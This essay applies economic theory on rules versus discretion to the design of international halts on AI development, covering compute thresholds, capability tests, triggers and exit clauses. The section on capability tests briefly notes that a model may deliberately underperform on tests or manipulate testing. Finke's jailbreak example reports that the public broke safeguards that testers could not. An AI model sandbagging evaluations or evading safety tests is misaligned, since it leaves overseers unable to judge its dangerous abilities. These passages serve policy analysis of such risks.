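Canzoneri conjectured that the best arrangement under private information would be complicated, because society could hold a central bank's past claims against it in many different ways. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) showed that a simple arrangement is best under fairly broad conditions. Society should legislate a cap on inflation and let the central bank do as it likes below the cap. The cap tightens as the temptation to inflate grows relative to the importance of the bank's private information, and if the temptation is strong enough, the cap leaves the bank no discretion.

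The cap works because a central bank is tempted only to create more inflation than people expect, not less. Society can trust its reasons for wanting lower inflation, since that would not exploit anyone. But when it wants higher inflation, nobody else can tell whether it has good reasons or is giving in to temptation. The cap allows moderate inflation and rules out anything higher, even in some cases where the bank has good reasons for it.

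The result carries over to the inflation model used here. Suppose that only the government sees s, that s is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range around zero, and that λ and k are 1. Below the cap the government chooses its preferred inflation rate, (e + 1 − s)/2, and people expect the average of what it will do. Choosing the cap that minimizes the expected loss gives these figures:

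| Variance of shocks, V | Best cap on inflation | How often the cap binds | Loss with the cap | Better of simple rule and discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 69% | 1.85 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 53% | 2.46 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 41% | 3.56 | 4 |

The cap does better than both the simple rule and full discretion in every row, though not as well as the ideal contingent rule. Comparing only the simple rule with discretion can therefore mislead a drafter. With these numbers, the simple rule beats discretion whenever V is below 2, but is the best available choice only when V is below one third. Between those values, a cap with some room under it is better than either.

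A stronger temptation reduces that room. If V is 2 and k doubles from 1 to 2, the best cap falls from 0.57 to 0.16. When k is about 2.45 or higher, the best cap is zero, which is the same as a simple rule of zero inflation.

Athey and colleagues also explain why the cap need not depend on what the bank did in earlier years. Society could discourage false claims by later punishing a bank that asks for high inflation. But the bank in their model wants what society wants, so punishing it makes everyone's future worse, unlike docking an employee's pay, which at least saves the employer money.

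Several assumptions lie behind the result:

- The bank shares society's goals, and its only fault is the temptation to create surprise inflation.
- Its private information in one period tells nobody anything about the next.
- Circumstances that make inflation more attractive do so consistently, so that the bank's preferred rate rises steadily with them.
- The probabilities of different shocks follow a reasonably smooth pattern. (In one of the authors' examples, a single jump in the pattern is enough to make a history-dependent arrangement better.)
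- Society can enforce the cap.

They also leave out rare events that nobody can foresee or quantify, and suggest handling those with escape clauses, which are stated conditions for suspending a rule.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, apply the same logic to personal saving. They model a person who expects to be tempted to overspend and wants to limit future choices, but who also expects to learn things later that nobody else can verify, such as how urgent a need is. They prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving.

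An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the person's current need for money is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times its average, and that under temptation the person gives the future only 80 percent of the weight it deserves. Someone with a true need of 1.3 then spends as though it were 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6, which is above the highest possible need of 1.5. Freedom at that end of the range leads only to overspending, so the rule can remove it without losing useful flexibility. The best minimum here binds in half of all cases. If the person gave the future only 50 percent of its proper weight, the minimum would bind in every case.

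A minimum alone is the best rule only if the likelihood of a need does not fall too sharply as its size increases. Otherwise, it may help to also remove some options in the middle of the range, or even to require the person to waste money. Amador and colleagues exclude payments that reward restraint and fees for using more freedom. They also apply the model to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, and under the same condition the best constitution simply caps spending.

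The equivalent of an inflation cap for AI is a ceiling on development, such as a limit on the computing power used in a single training run. A state could stay as far below the ceiling as it liked but could not exceed it, whatever it claimed to have learned. The theory supports a full halt, which is a ceiling of zero, if the temptation to resume is strong and the state is unlikely to learn much privately that would justify resuming. If the temptation is weaker or private knowledge matters more, a ceiling above zero is better. Such a ceiling is closer to the speed limit that Amodei proposed than to a pause.

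Athey and colleagues would let an inflation cap vary with public information. A ceiling on AI development could likewise move with published measurements or joint inspection findings, but it should not move because one state reports good results from tests nobody else has seen.

Some of the assumptions do not hold for a halt. What a state privately learns about AI this year will still matter next year, so a ceiling that ignores history may no longer be best. A government might also be tempted to prolong a halt, for instance to protect a favoured company from new competitors, and a ceiling would not prevent that. Even within economics, a simple cap is not always best. Fujiwara shows in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information* that when current inflation also depends on what people expect later, the best arrangement has a floor as well as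 a cap, and both depend on past events.

The assumption of shared goals is the most serious difficulty. The assumption is reasonable when a state is trying to restrain its own later governments, and a ceiling can make that state's promise more believable. But a rival does not share the state's goals, and would look for whatever activity under the ceiling gained it most. The drafters therefore need to set the ceiling low enough that a state working right up to it gains no dangerous advantage, even if their estimates of temptation and uncertainty would have allowed a higher one.

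### Whether to commit now or wait

A government can usually adopt a rule later if it doesn't adopt one now, but a rule is hard to undo. Committing to a rule is therefore like making an irreversible investment, such as building a factory. A company may delay a factory that looks profitable on average because waiting lets it avoid building in a slump. Haubrich and Ritter apply this reasoning to policy rules.

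Their 1992 paper has a small example about a bank regulator who can bail out failing banks or commit never to do so. There are two periods, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good period, refusing bailouts yields 6.2 and allowing them yields 4.2. In a bad period, refusing yields 0, because it causes a panic, and allowing bailouts again yields 4.2. If the first period is good, the regulator's expected payoffs over both periods are:

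- commit now: 6.2 + ½(6.2 + 0) = 9.3
- never commit: 4.2 + ½(4.2 + 4.2) = 8.4
- wait, and commit next period if it is good: 4.2 + ½(6.2 + 4.2) = 9.4

The regulator does better to wait than to adopt the rule immediately, even though a permanent rule is worth more than permanent discretion (9.3 against 8.4). By waiting, the regulator loses 2 in the first period but avoids being stuck with the rule if the second period turns out bad.

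Only the bad outcomes determine the value of waiting. If refusing bailouts in a good second period became more valuable, a regulator who had waited would gain just as much as one who had already committed, because both would be refusing bailouts by then. Haubrich and Ritter borrow the term "bad news principle" for this. For a halt, bad news is anything that would make a state regret committing, such as proof that its rival had restarted. Evidence that the halt would work well in ordinary conditions makes it more attractive, but does not reduce the value of waiting to see whether conditions stay ordinary.

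The option to wait has value only because the rule is imperfect. A government would never regret adopting the ideal contingent rule, so it would have no reason to delay. A halt with well-chosen exceptions is therefore easier to adopt early than a rigid one, provided that outsiders can verify the exceptions.

The 1995 paper adds the option to wait to the inflation model, with λ equal to one half, k equal to 1 and V close to 1. The simple rule beats discretion on average, and a government that had to choose one of them forever would choose the rule whatever the current shock. A government that can wait commits only if the current shock is between about −1.02 and 1.02, so it waits about 30 percent of the time. Raising the variance by a tenth increases this to about 35 percent. The delays are short, with a 0.25 percent chance of going five years without committing, but shocks in this example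 last only a year. Developments in AI fade more slowly, so a state that found a reason to wait might still have it several years later.

A rule already in force has a similar advantage. In a fuller version of the model, the government incurs one loss when it adopts the rule and another when it abandons it. It adopts the rule when shocks are mild enough, abandons it when they are severe enough, and in between keeps whichever arrangement it already has. Economists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*. Haubrich and Ritter see it in the Fed's fight against inflation under Volcker. The Fed changed policy after inflation of nearly 9 percent in 1978, and it did not stop when inflation fell just below that level but continued until inflation had settled near 4 percent in 1982. No halt to AI development was in force at the end of 2026, so uncertainty about AI favoured continued development,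 though the same uncertainty would have been a reason to keep a halt already in force.

Governments also make the decision under the pressures of the time. Haubrich and Ritter quote a Fed governor, Martha Seger, who told colleagues in February 1990 that while one congressman held hearings on zero inflation, the rest of Congress would be demanding to know why unemployment was rising in an election year. Proposals to halt AI development will face similar pressures, and may have a better chance just after an alarming incident than during a recession.

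All this holds only if the government can still commit later. That is doubtful for a halt, which needs a rival willing to join. Two states that are roughly level both have something to gain from a joint halt. If one gets far ahead, it has less reason to sign and the other has less to offer. The growing use of AI to build AI could quickly create such a lead.

The regulator example shows how much the assumption matters. Let c be the probability that the chance to commit disappears before the second period. If that period is good, a regulator who waited gets 4.2 instead of 6.2 with probability c, so the expected payoff from waiting falls to 9.4 − c. Committing now still yields 9.3, so it is better than waiting if c is more than 10 percent. This threshold depends on the invented payoffs, and waiting would have a larger advantage if the bad outcome were worse. If refusing bailouts in a bad period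 had a payoff of −2, committing now would yield only 8.3, and waiting would be better even if the opportunity were certain to close.

A government can also remain able to commit but have more to lose by doing so. In Haubrich and Ritter's model, as the loss from adopting the rule grows, the range of shocks in which a government will commit shrinks until it never commits, although it would have done so when the loss was smaller. Each new data centre, and each investor who depends on continued development, could increase the loss from a halt in this way.

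In the paper's example, by contrast, making the rule harder to leave hardly affects the government's willingness to adopt it, because shocks large enough to make the government leave are rare. This is not a safe assumption for drafters of an AI pause, because such shocks may be common there, and a state that expects to want to leave will care a great deal about how hard it is to do so.

Waiting might also improve the chances of an agreement. The Hugging Face break-in made slowing down respectable within the industry within weeks, and a worse incident might do the same among governments. But a state that waits for such an incident still needs to be able to act if one happens. Preparing inspectors, agreeing on measurements and drafting a text all take time, and a state can do them without committing to a halt.

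## Choosing what starts and ends the halt

A *trigger* is a measured event that starts or ends a halt without a further decision. To write one, the drafters must choose what to measure, how to measure it and what value is too high. Economists faced the same choices when they tried to turn the general case for rules into a formula a central bank could use.

### The Taylor rule

The best-known formula comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, described a rule for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls:

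interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

Inflation here is the rise in prices over the past year, and the output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend. If inflation is 2 percent and output is on trend, the interest rate is 4 percent. If inflation is 3 percent and output is 1 percent above trend, the rate is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6 percent. Each extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

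The formula came close to the Fed's decisions between 1987 and 1992, except when the Fed lowered rates after the 1987 stock market crash. Taylor still meant it as a guide, writing that operating such a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer."

Taylor illustrated this with the oil shock of 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 in October. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a 50 percent rise lasting a year would raise the general price level by about 1 percent and later reduce output by about as much. Under the formula, the extra inflation would add 1.5 percentage points to the interest rate, and the fall in output would later take off only 0.5. But traders expected the shortage to pass, and the price of oil for delivery at the end of 1991 had risen by only about $4. Taylor concluded that the Fed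 should ignore the formula in this case, because higher interest rates would have slowed the economy to fight a price rise that was about to reverse. He suggested that Fed staff show policymakers the formula's result before each meeting, alongside their other forecasts, which is roughly the practice Blinder remembered from his time at the Fed.

### Figures that change afterwards

A committee would also have had difficulty following the formula exactly, because statisticians revise their figures for output and prices for months or years, and economists can only estimate the trend in output. Taylor had tested his formula on revised figures. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the formula's results for 1987 to 1992 from the estimates Fed staff had at the time.

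The two sets of figures often implied quite different interest rates. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached nearly 2 points at its largest. The quarterly change in the Fed's actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Predicting that the Fed would leave its rate unchanged would have worked better than applying the formula to the staff's own forecasts. The average difference came mainly from the output gap, which averaged −1.25 percent in the staff's estimates at the time and −0.23 percent in later data.

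Waiting a few months for better data would not have helped much. Over the four quarters after a decision, revisions changed the implied interest rate by as much as 1.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.67.

Revised figures can also make outsiders misjudge what a policymaker did. Later data suggested that the Fed had kept its rate below the one Taylor's formula prescribed in 1992, and some observers explained that it was helping the economy through financial strain. Orphanides found that the rate was above the prescribed one when the formula was applied to the data available in 1992. Similarly, a state that obeyed a halt's trigger using the figures it had could appear to have cheated a year later. The text should therefore specify which figures count and on what date, and apply any later revision only to future obligations.

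This experience suggests several tests for a trigger. Both sides must be able to measure it, which is a problem for anything like the output gap, because each side could defend its own estimate of the trend. It must be timely, since a figure that takes a year to settle is of little use in stopping a training run that lasts weeks or months. It must also track the danger itself, and the oil shock shows how a usually informative measure can mislead. Finally, it must be hard to game. Taylor could ignore this test because nobody manages a country's output to move the Fed's interest rate, but an AI developer that knows the threshold can plan to stay just below it.

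### Training compute

Most proposals for limiting AI rely on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the total in advance, and outsiders can check it because training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers.

The proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ operations (1 followed by 21 zeros) to 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that pose a "systemic risk", and an executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The highest of these thresholds is 100,000 times the lowest, partly because they carry different obligations.

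The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can be made safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

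| Size of training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, inspection of code and data, approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can stop people from improving them substantially by separately limiting further training.

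The lower limit is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and roughly two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. A trigger based on inspecting completed runs would therefore come too late, and the draft requires approval before a run begins.

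Compute does well on measurement and timing, and the draft rules out some obvious ways to game it. Developers can't reduce their total by using a less precise number format, since inspectors count the operations in two ways and take the higher figure. Fine-tuning also counts as training. But the limits do not count the operations that a finished model uses to answer questions, and some models give better answers when they can compute for longer. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should include these operations.

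The main weakness of compute is that it tracks danger only loosely. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use compute as a substitute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### How a fixed line loosens

Compute becomes a less accurate substitute for ability as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after one year what had needed 3 × 10²⁴ at the start, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. After five years it would achieve what had needed 2.4 × 10²⁶, so a fixed limit on compute would be closer to a slowdown than to a halt.

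To keep the limit on ability constant, the drafters would have to divide the compute limit by three every year. It would fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and reach 10²² after a little over four. By then, a group with 16 chips could train a forbidden model in a week. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Developers whose runs need approval could use only techniques on an approved list.

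The text could instead lower the limit automatically by a factor of three each year. This would be simple to write, but it depends on a rate of progress that nobody observes directly, much as Taylor's formula depends on trend output. If the computation needed fell by only half each year, the scheduled limit would be less than a third of what it should be after three years. If it fell to a fifth each year, the limit would be more than four times what it should be. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

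The usual answer is to review the threshold regularly. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues examined call for a review at least once a year, and two researchers they cite think a threshold may need revising every couple of months. But someone must then have the power to change the threshold, which brings back some of the discretion the trigger was supposed to remove. The medium-sized runs that the draft allows could at least provide evidence for a review, because inspectors would see how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of computation.

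### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does. A halt might begin, for example, when tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could carry out a major cyberattack without human help.

Such tests are still unreliable. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot certify a model as safe. A high score can also mislead. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping someone build a weapon. Righetti suggests working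 backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether access to the model helps non-experts with the real task.

Righetti's argument suggests using a simple test to clear models and a more demanding one to start a halt. But the simple test works only if the model does not deliberately underperform, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. A developer that wants to continue also has a reason to test its model half-heartedly. In a halt between rivals, both sides would need access to the model and would have to agree on how hard the testers must try to bring out its abilities.

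Tests may also come too late. Testers can examine a model only once it at least partly exists, so the most dangerous model may already be on a company's computers when the trigger is reached. The MIRI draft deals with this by applying a compute threshold before any tests. A training run above 10²² operations needs approval, inspectors can examine partly trained versions of the model, and the coalition's technical body can pause the run if those versions' abilities look worrying.

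### The speed of progress and incidents

A trigger could also depend on how fast AI is improving. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 sets a threshold that is crossed when the company judges that a model could make AI advance as far in one year as it did in two at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Crossing it would lead to stronger security, closer monitoring of the company's own AI work and outside review of its risk reports, but it would not stop development.

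This threshold addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement, but it would be hard to use as a trigger between rivals. Someone has to decide how much progress took place between 2018 and 2024, and then judge how a model *could* affect the pace of progress, which is different from the observed pace. Anthropic makes that judgement itself and says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle such questions. It adds that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

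An observed rate would be easier for outsiders to check, but slow to reveal a change. Suppose the two states measured only improvements in training methods. At the usual rate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by about 24 percent in three months, and at double that rate it falls by about 42 percent. The states might need several quarters of data to be sure which rate they were seeing, and any faster progress would accumulate in the meantime. A single invention as important as the transformer could also set off the trigger, even if AI had contributed nothing to it.

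One advantage of using incidents is that both sides can often see them. The break-in at Hugging Face changed opinion within the industry as no compute figure had. But an incident happens only after someone has built and used the system, and the worst ones might leave no chance to respond. Minor incidents are also so common that a count would need a strict definition. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep limits in place could cause incidents deliberately. A rival could do the same to start a halt when it suited them.

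None of these measures meets every criterion. Compute is the best measure for deciding in advance which training runs need attention, and capability tests are better for deciding what to do about them. Incidents are more useful as a reason to call an urgent review than as an automatic trigger, because their causes are often disputed.

### Where to put the line

Even a good measure will sometimes stop a harmless training run (a *false alarm*) or let a dangerous one through (a *missed alarm*). Lowering the threshold for a halt reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. The best threshold depends on how common dangerous runs are, how often the measure is wrong, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

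Suppose that developers propose 1,000 training runs and that 20 of them, or 2 percent, would produce a dangerous model. Dangerous runs tend to be larger, but the sizes overlap. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would stop 30 percent of the safe runs (294 false alarms) and miss 5 percent of the dangerous ones (one missed alarm). If each false alarm is a loss of 1 and each missed alarm a loss of 100, the total loss is 294 + 100 = 394. The next table shows the total for other thresholds and other losses. All the numbers are invented.

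| Line | False alarms | Missed alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 588 | 0.2 | 592 | 608 | 788 |
| 10²⁴ | 294 | 1 | 314 | 394 | 1,294 |
| 10²⁵ | 98 | 4 | 178 | 498 | 4,098 |
| 10²⁶ | 20 | 12 | 260 | 1,220 | 12,020 |

If a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one, the line should be at 10²⁴, which is the best of these lines for any ratio between about 65 and 368. The line should be ten times higher if the ratio is 20 and ten times lower if it is 1,000. Two states could therefore agree on every measurement and still want different lines because one fears AI more than the other.

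The best line also depends on the share of proposed runs that are dangerous. If that share were 10 percent and a missed alarm still counted as a loss of 100, the best line would fall to 10²³. If training methods improved at the threefold annual rate, dangerous models would need only a tenth as much computation after about two years. A line left at 10²⁴ would then miss four of the 20 dangerous runs instead of one, and the total loss would rise from 394 to 694 if the safe runs stayed the same size.

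A well-chosen threshold can look like a mistake to the developers it restricts. A threshold of 10²⁴ stops 313 runs, only 19 of them dangerous, so about 94 percent of the affected developers could truthfully say their model would have done no harm. The drafters should expect this complaint and publish their reasoning beforehand, since each stopped run will otherwise look like evidence that the threshold is too low.

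The threshold for halting the whole industry should be higher than the threshold for stopping a single run, because a false alarm would do more damage. If it did five times as much damage, the ratio would fall from 100 to 20 and the best threshold in the table would rise to 10²⁵.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. A monthly test that wrongly signals danger 2 percent of the time has about a 21 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the errors were independent, requiring two bad results in a row would cut that to about 0.4 percent but add a month's delay. But errors in a measure often persist. Orphanides found that revisions to estimates of trend output tended to last and could even grow over several quarters, and a flawed capability test will probably be wrong in the same way next month. Adding a different kind of test is therefore more useful than repeating the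 first.

### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

A halt can end on a set date, when a measured condition is met, or by a vote. The Federal Reserve tried the first two in quick succession after the 2008 financial crisis to convince people that interest rates would stay low.

The Federal Reserve first tied its guidance on interest rates to dates. In September 2012 it expected to keep its rate near zero at least through mid-2015, according to *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2012). Many members of its rate-setting committee thought numerical conditions would work better than dates, because people could then adjust their expectations as economic news came in. Others worried that the numbers would be too simple, or that the public would mistake them for automatic triggers, as the minutes quoted by ForexLive show.

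In December the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep its interest rate between 0 and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, forecast inflation was no higher than 2.5 percent, and people continued to expect low inflation in the longer term. Unemployment was then 7.7 percent. Appelbaum (2012) reported in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* that the Fed had never before publicized such a specific economic objective.

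At his March 2013 press conference, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, insisted that these conditions were "thresholds, not triggers" (*Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*). A trigger would have required the Fed to raise rates once unemployment fell to 6.5 percent. The threshold meant only that the Fed did not expect to raise them sooner, and left it free to decide what to do afterwards.

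In December 2012, the Fed described the threshold as consistent with its earlier date of mid-2015, but unemployment then fell faster than officials had forecast. They had expected it to be between 6.0 and 6.8 percent at the end of 2015, and it was already down to 6.7 percent by March 2014. Inflation was also lower than they had expected. An automatic trigger would soon have required higher interest rates even though inflation was still below the Fed's 2 percent target.

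In December 2013 the Fed softened its wording, saying that rates would probably stay low "well past the time" when unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014 it dropped the number and said that it would consider a wide range of information. In the *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), the Fed's new chair, Janet Yellen, explained that people wanted to know what would happen after unemployment passed the threshold. She added that the committee had never thought a single figure could sum up the labour market.

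The Fed had not broken its commitment, since unemployment was still above 6.5 percent and rates were still near zero. But one committee member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording because he believed it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to raise inflation to 2 percent (Federal Reserve, 2014).

A less formal marker caused more confusion. In June 2013 Bernanke said the Fed would probably stop buying bonds when unemployment was around 7 percent, which he expected in mid-2014. Unemployment fell to 7 percent before the end of 2013, when the Fed had not even begun to reduce its purchases, as the Washington Examiner's *Jobless rate now at 7 percent* (2013) pointed out.

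A threshold is a safer way to end an AI halt than a trigger. A promise to stay halted *at least until* some condition holds protects a rival against an early restart. It doesn't force both states to resume development if the condition is met for the wrong reason, for instance if reported incidents fall because companies have stopped reporting them. The Fed's experience also suggests that a threshold becomes less informative as it gets closer, because people then need to know what comes next. The agreement could address this by requiring a joint review within a fixed time after the threshold is reached.

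The comparison is limited because the Fed could rewrite its threshold at a single meeting. That did little harm when the aim was to guide investors, but a rival state deciding whether to halt would have little use for a condition that the other state could rewrite alone.

### How existing treaties and proposals end

Finke's paper, subtitled *Objectives and Exit*, examines in detail how limits on AI should end. It considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specifies what must be achieved for the treaty to end. They mainly set out what happens when a country wants to leave.

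Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four standards, listed here from most to least weight. Accuracy is whether the condition reflects a real fall in the danger. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves each state. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met. Precedent is whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
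|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable but also notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. The overall pattern is more convincing. A date is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but the danger may be just as great when that date arrives. Progress in safety is what the states care about, but it is much harder to measure.

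Finke gives an example of how hard this is. In one experiment, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the first test had been the exit condition, the halt would have ended while the system was still vulnerable.

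Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions for lifting their restrictions, including years of demonstrated success in solving AI safety problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions come closer to the real question, but they leave much to judgement. States that wanted to resume development could claim that experts agreed, for example, even if those that wanted to continue the halt could cite a dissenter.

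Finke recommends that states agree to limit AI for five years and decide later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. An organisation set up at the start would propose these conditions, and the states would have to accept them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

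Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke chose this notice period so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no such country existed. A disadvantage of the short notice is that a member that wanted to race could withdraw and legally resume development after four months.

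Nobody yet knows the right exit condition, and the proposal has the merit of allowing for this. Five years of limits would give researchers time to find out, and the prospect of a second stage gives each state some reason to protect its reputation during the first. But Finke acknowledges that if developers expect the agreement to lapse, they may use its last part to prepare for a rapid restart. They could build data centres and improve their training methods without exceeding the cap, so the first models trained afterwards would be much more capable than any before them.

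Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce that jump. If the states doubled the limit every six months, it would take a little over three years to go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and they could stop if models at one level proved dangerous. Effective computation would still grow quickly if training methods were improving threefold each year. The limit itself would rise fourfold each year, so the combined increase would be twelvefold.

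What happens when the states fail to agree matters as much as the condition. Under Finke's proposal, extending the limits requires agreement, so a state that wants to resume can wait out the five years and refuse. With the payoffs used earlier for two states, both would extend, because a joint halt is worth 3 to each and a joint race only 1. But a state that had come to expect to win the race might refuse. If the halt instead continued until both states voted to end it, the more cautious one could prolong it indefinitely, and the other might eventually withdraw. An automatic two-year extension, which the states could shorten only by a joint vote, would prevent one state from ending the halt by refusing to negotiate. It would also give the other a date by which it could expect the question to be reopened.

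## Choosing who applies the rule and who can change it

Even with a precise trigger, somebody has to decide whether a training run has crossed it, when to revise the threshold and whether to extend the halt. If the government that promised the halt makes these decisions, the temptation to resume development will influence them. The government can instead delegate them to another body. Most of what economists know about delegation comes from central banks.

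### The conservative central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Economists call such a banker *conservative*, whatever the banker's politics.

Take the inflation model with λ and k equal to 1 and shocks with a variance of 2, so that the simple rule and discretion both give an expected loss of 3. The government now hands the choice of inflation to a banker who gives output a weight, w, of 0.4 instead of 1. The banker chooses

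p = wk − ws/(1 + w)

People therefore expect inflation of 0.4, compared with 1 when the government decides. The banker still responds to shocks, though less strongly. In a recession where s is −2, the banker adds 0.57 points of inflation, whereas the government would have added 1. Society judges the outcome by its own weights, so its expected loss is

k² + w²k² + V(1 + w²)/(1 + w)² = 1 + 0.16 + 1.18 = 2.34

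The next table gives the best banker for each size of shock, alongside the arrangements from earlier sections.

| Variance of shocks, V | Simple rule | Discretion | Best cap | Best banker | Best banker's weight on output | Ideal contingent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.56 | 3.47 | 0.53 | 3 |

A central banker can be too conservative. One who ignored output would do exactly what the simple rule prescribes, and with V at 2 the loss would return to 3. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff gives the example of a country that needs to inflate away part of its debt to prepare for a war but has a central banker who cares only about inflation. The best banker is less conservative when shocks are larger.

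The best banker also does slightly better here than the best cap. A cap does nothing until inflation reaches it and then prevents any further response, while the banker holds back a little every year. But the government has to find such a person, and Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff thought certainty was unnecessary, as long as the government could sort candidates by their careers, associates and past statements. Candidates to run an AI halt would be harder to sort, because few people have a record of enforcing limits on AI.

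### A penalty for inflation

In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh proposed keeping a central banker who shares society's goals and penalising that banker for inflation. Suppose the banker loses an amount t for each percentage point of inflation. Expected inflation is then λk − t/2, so a penalty of 2λk, which is 2 in the example, brings it to zero. The penalty for an extra point of inflation is the same in a boom as in a recession, so the banker responds to shocks as before. The result is the ideal contingent rule, with an expected loss of 2.

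Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an inflation target can have the same effect. The government tells the banker to aim for the best inflation rate minus the amount by which discretion would overshoot it. In the example, the target is −1, the banker overshoots it by 1 on average, and inflation averages zero.

Both methods require the government to know how strong the temptation is. If k rises from 1 to 2 and the penalty stays at 2, average inflation rises to 1 and the expected loss to 6. A conservative banker with a weight of 0.4 would keep average inflation at 0.8 and the loss at 5.82. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood study a temptation that varies because wage-setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts. If the banker's contract or target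 cannot remove all of that variation, the government should still appoint a conservative banker.

No one has measured how strong the temptation to break an AI halt is, and it is probably growing. Drafters would therefore be safer relying on cautious officials than on a penalty that has to be exactly the right size.

### Independence and inflation

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, studies of central bank independence mostly consider how isolated the governing board is from politics, whether the bank can refuse to finance budget deficits, and whether stable prices are its main goal.

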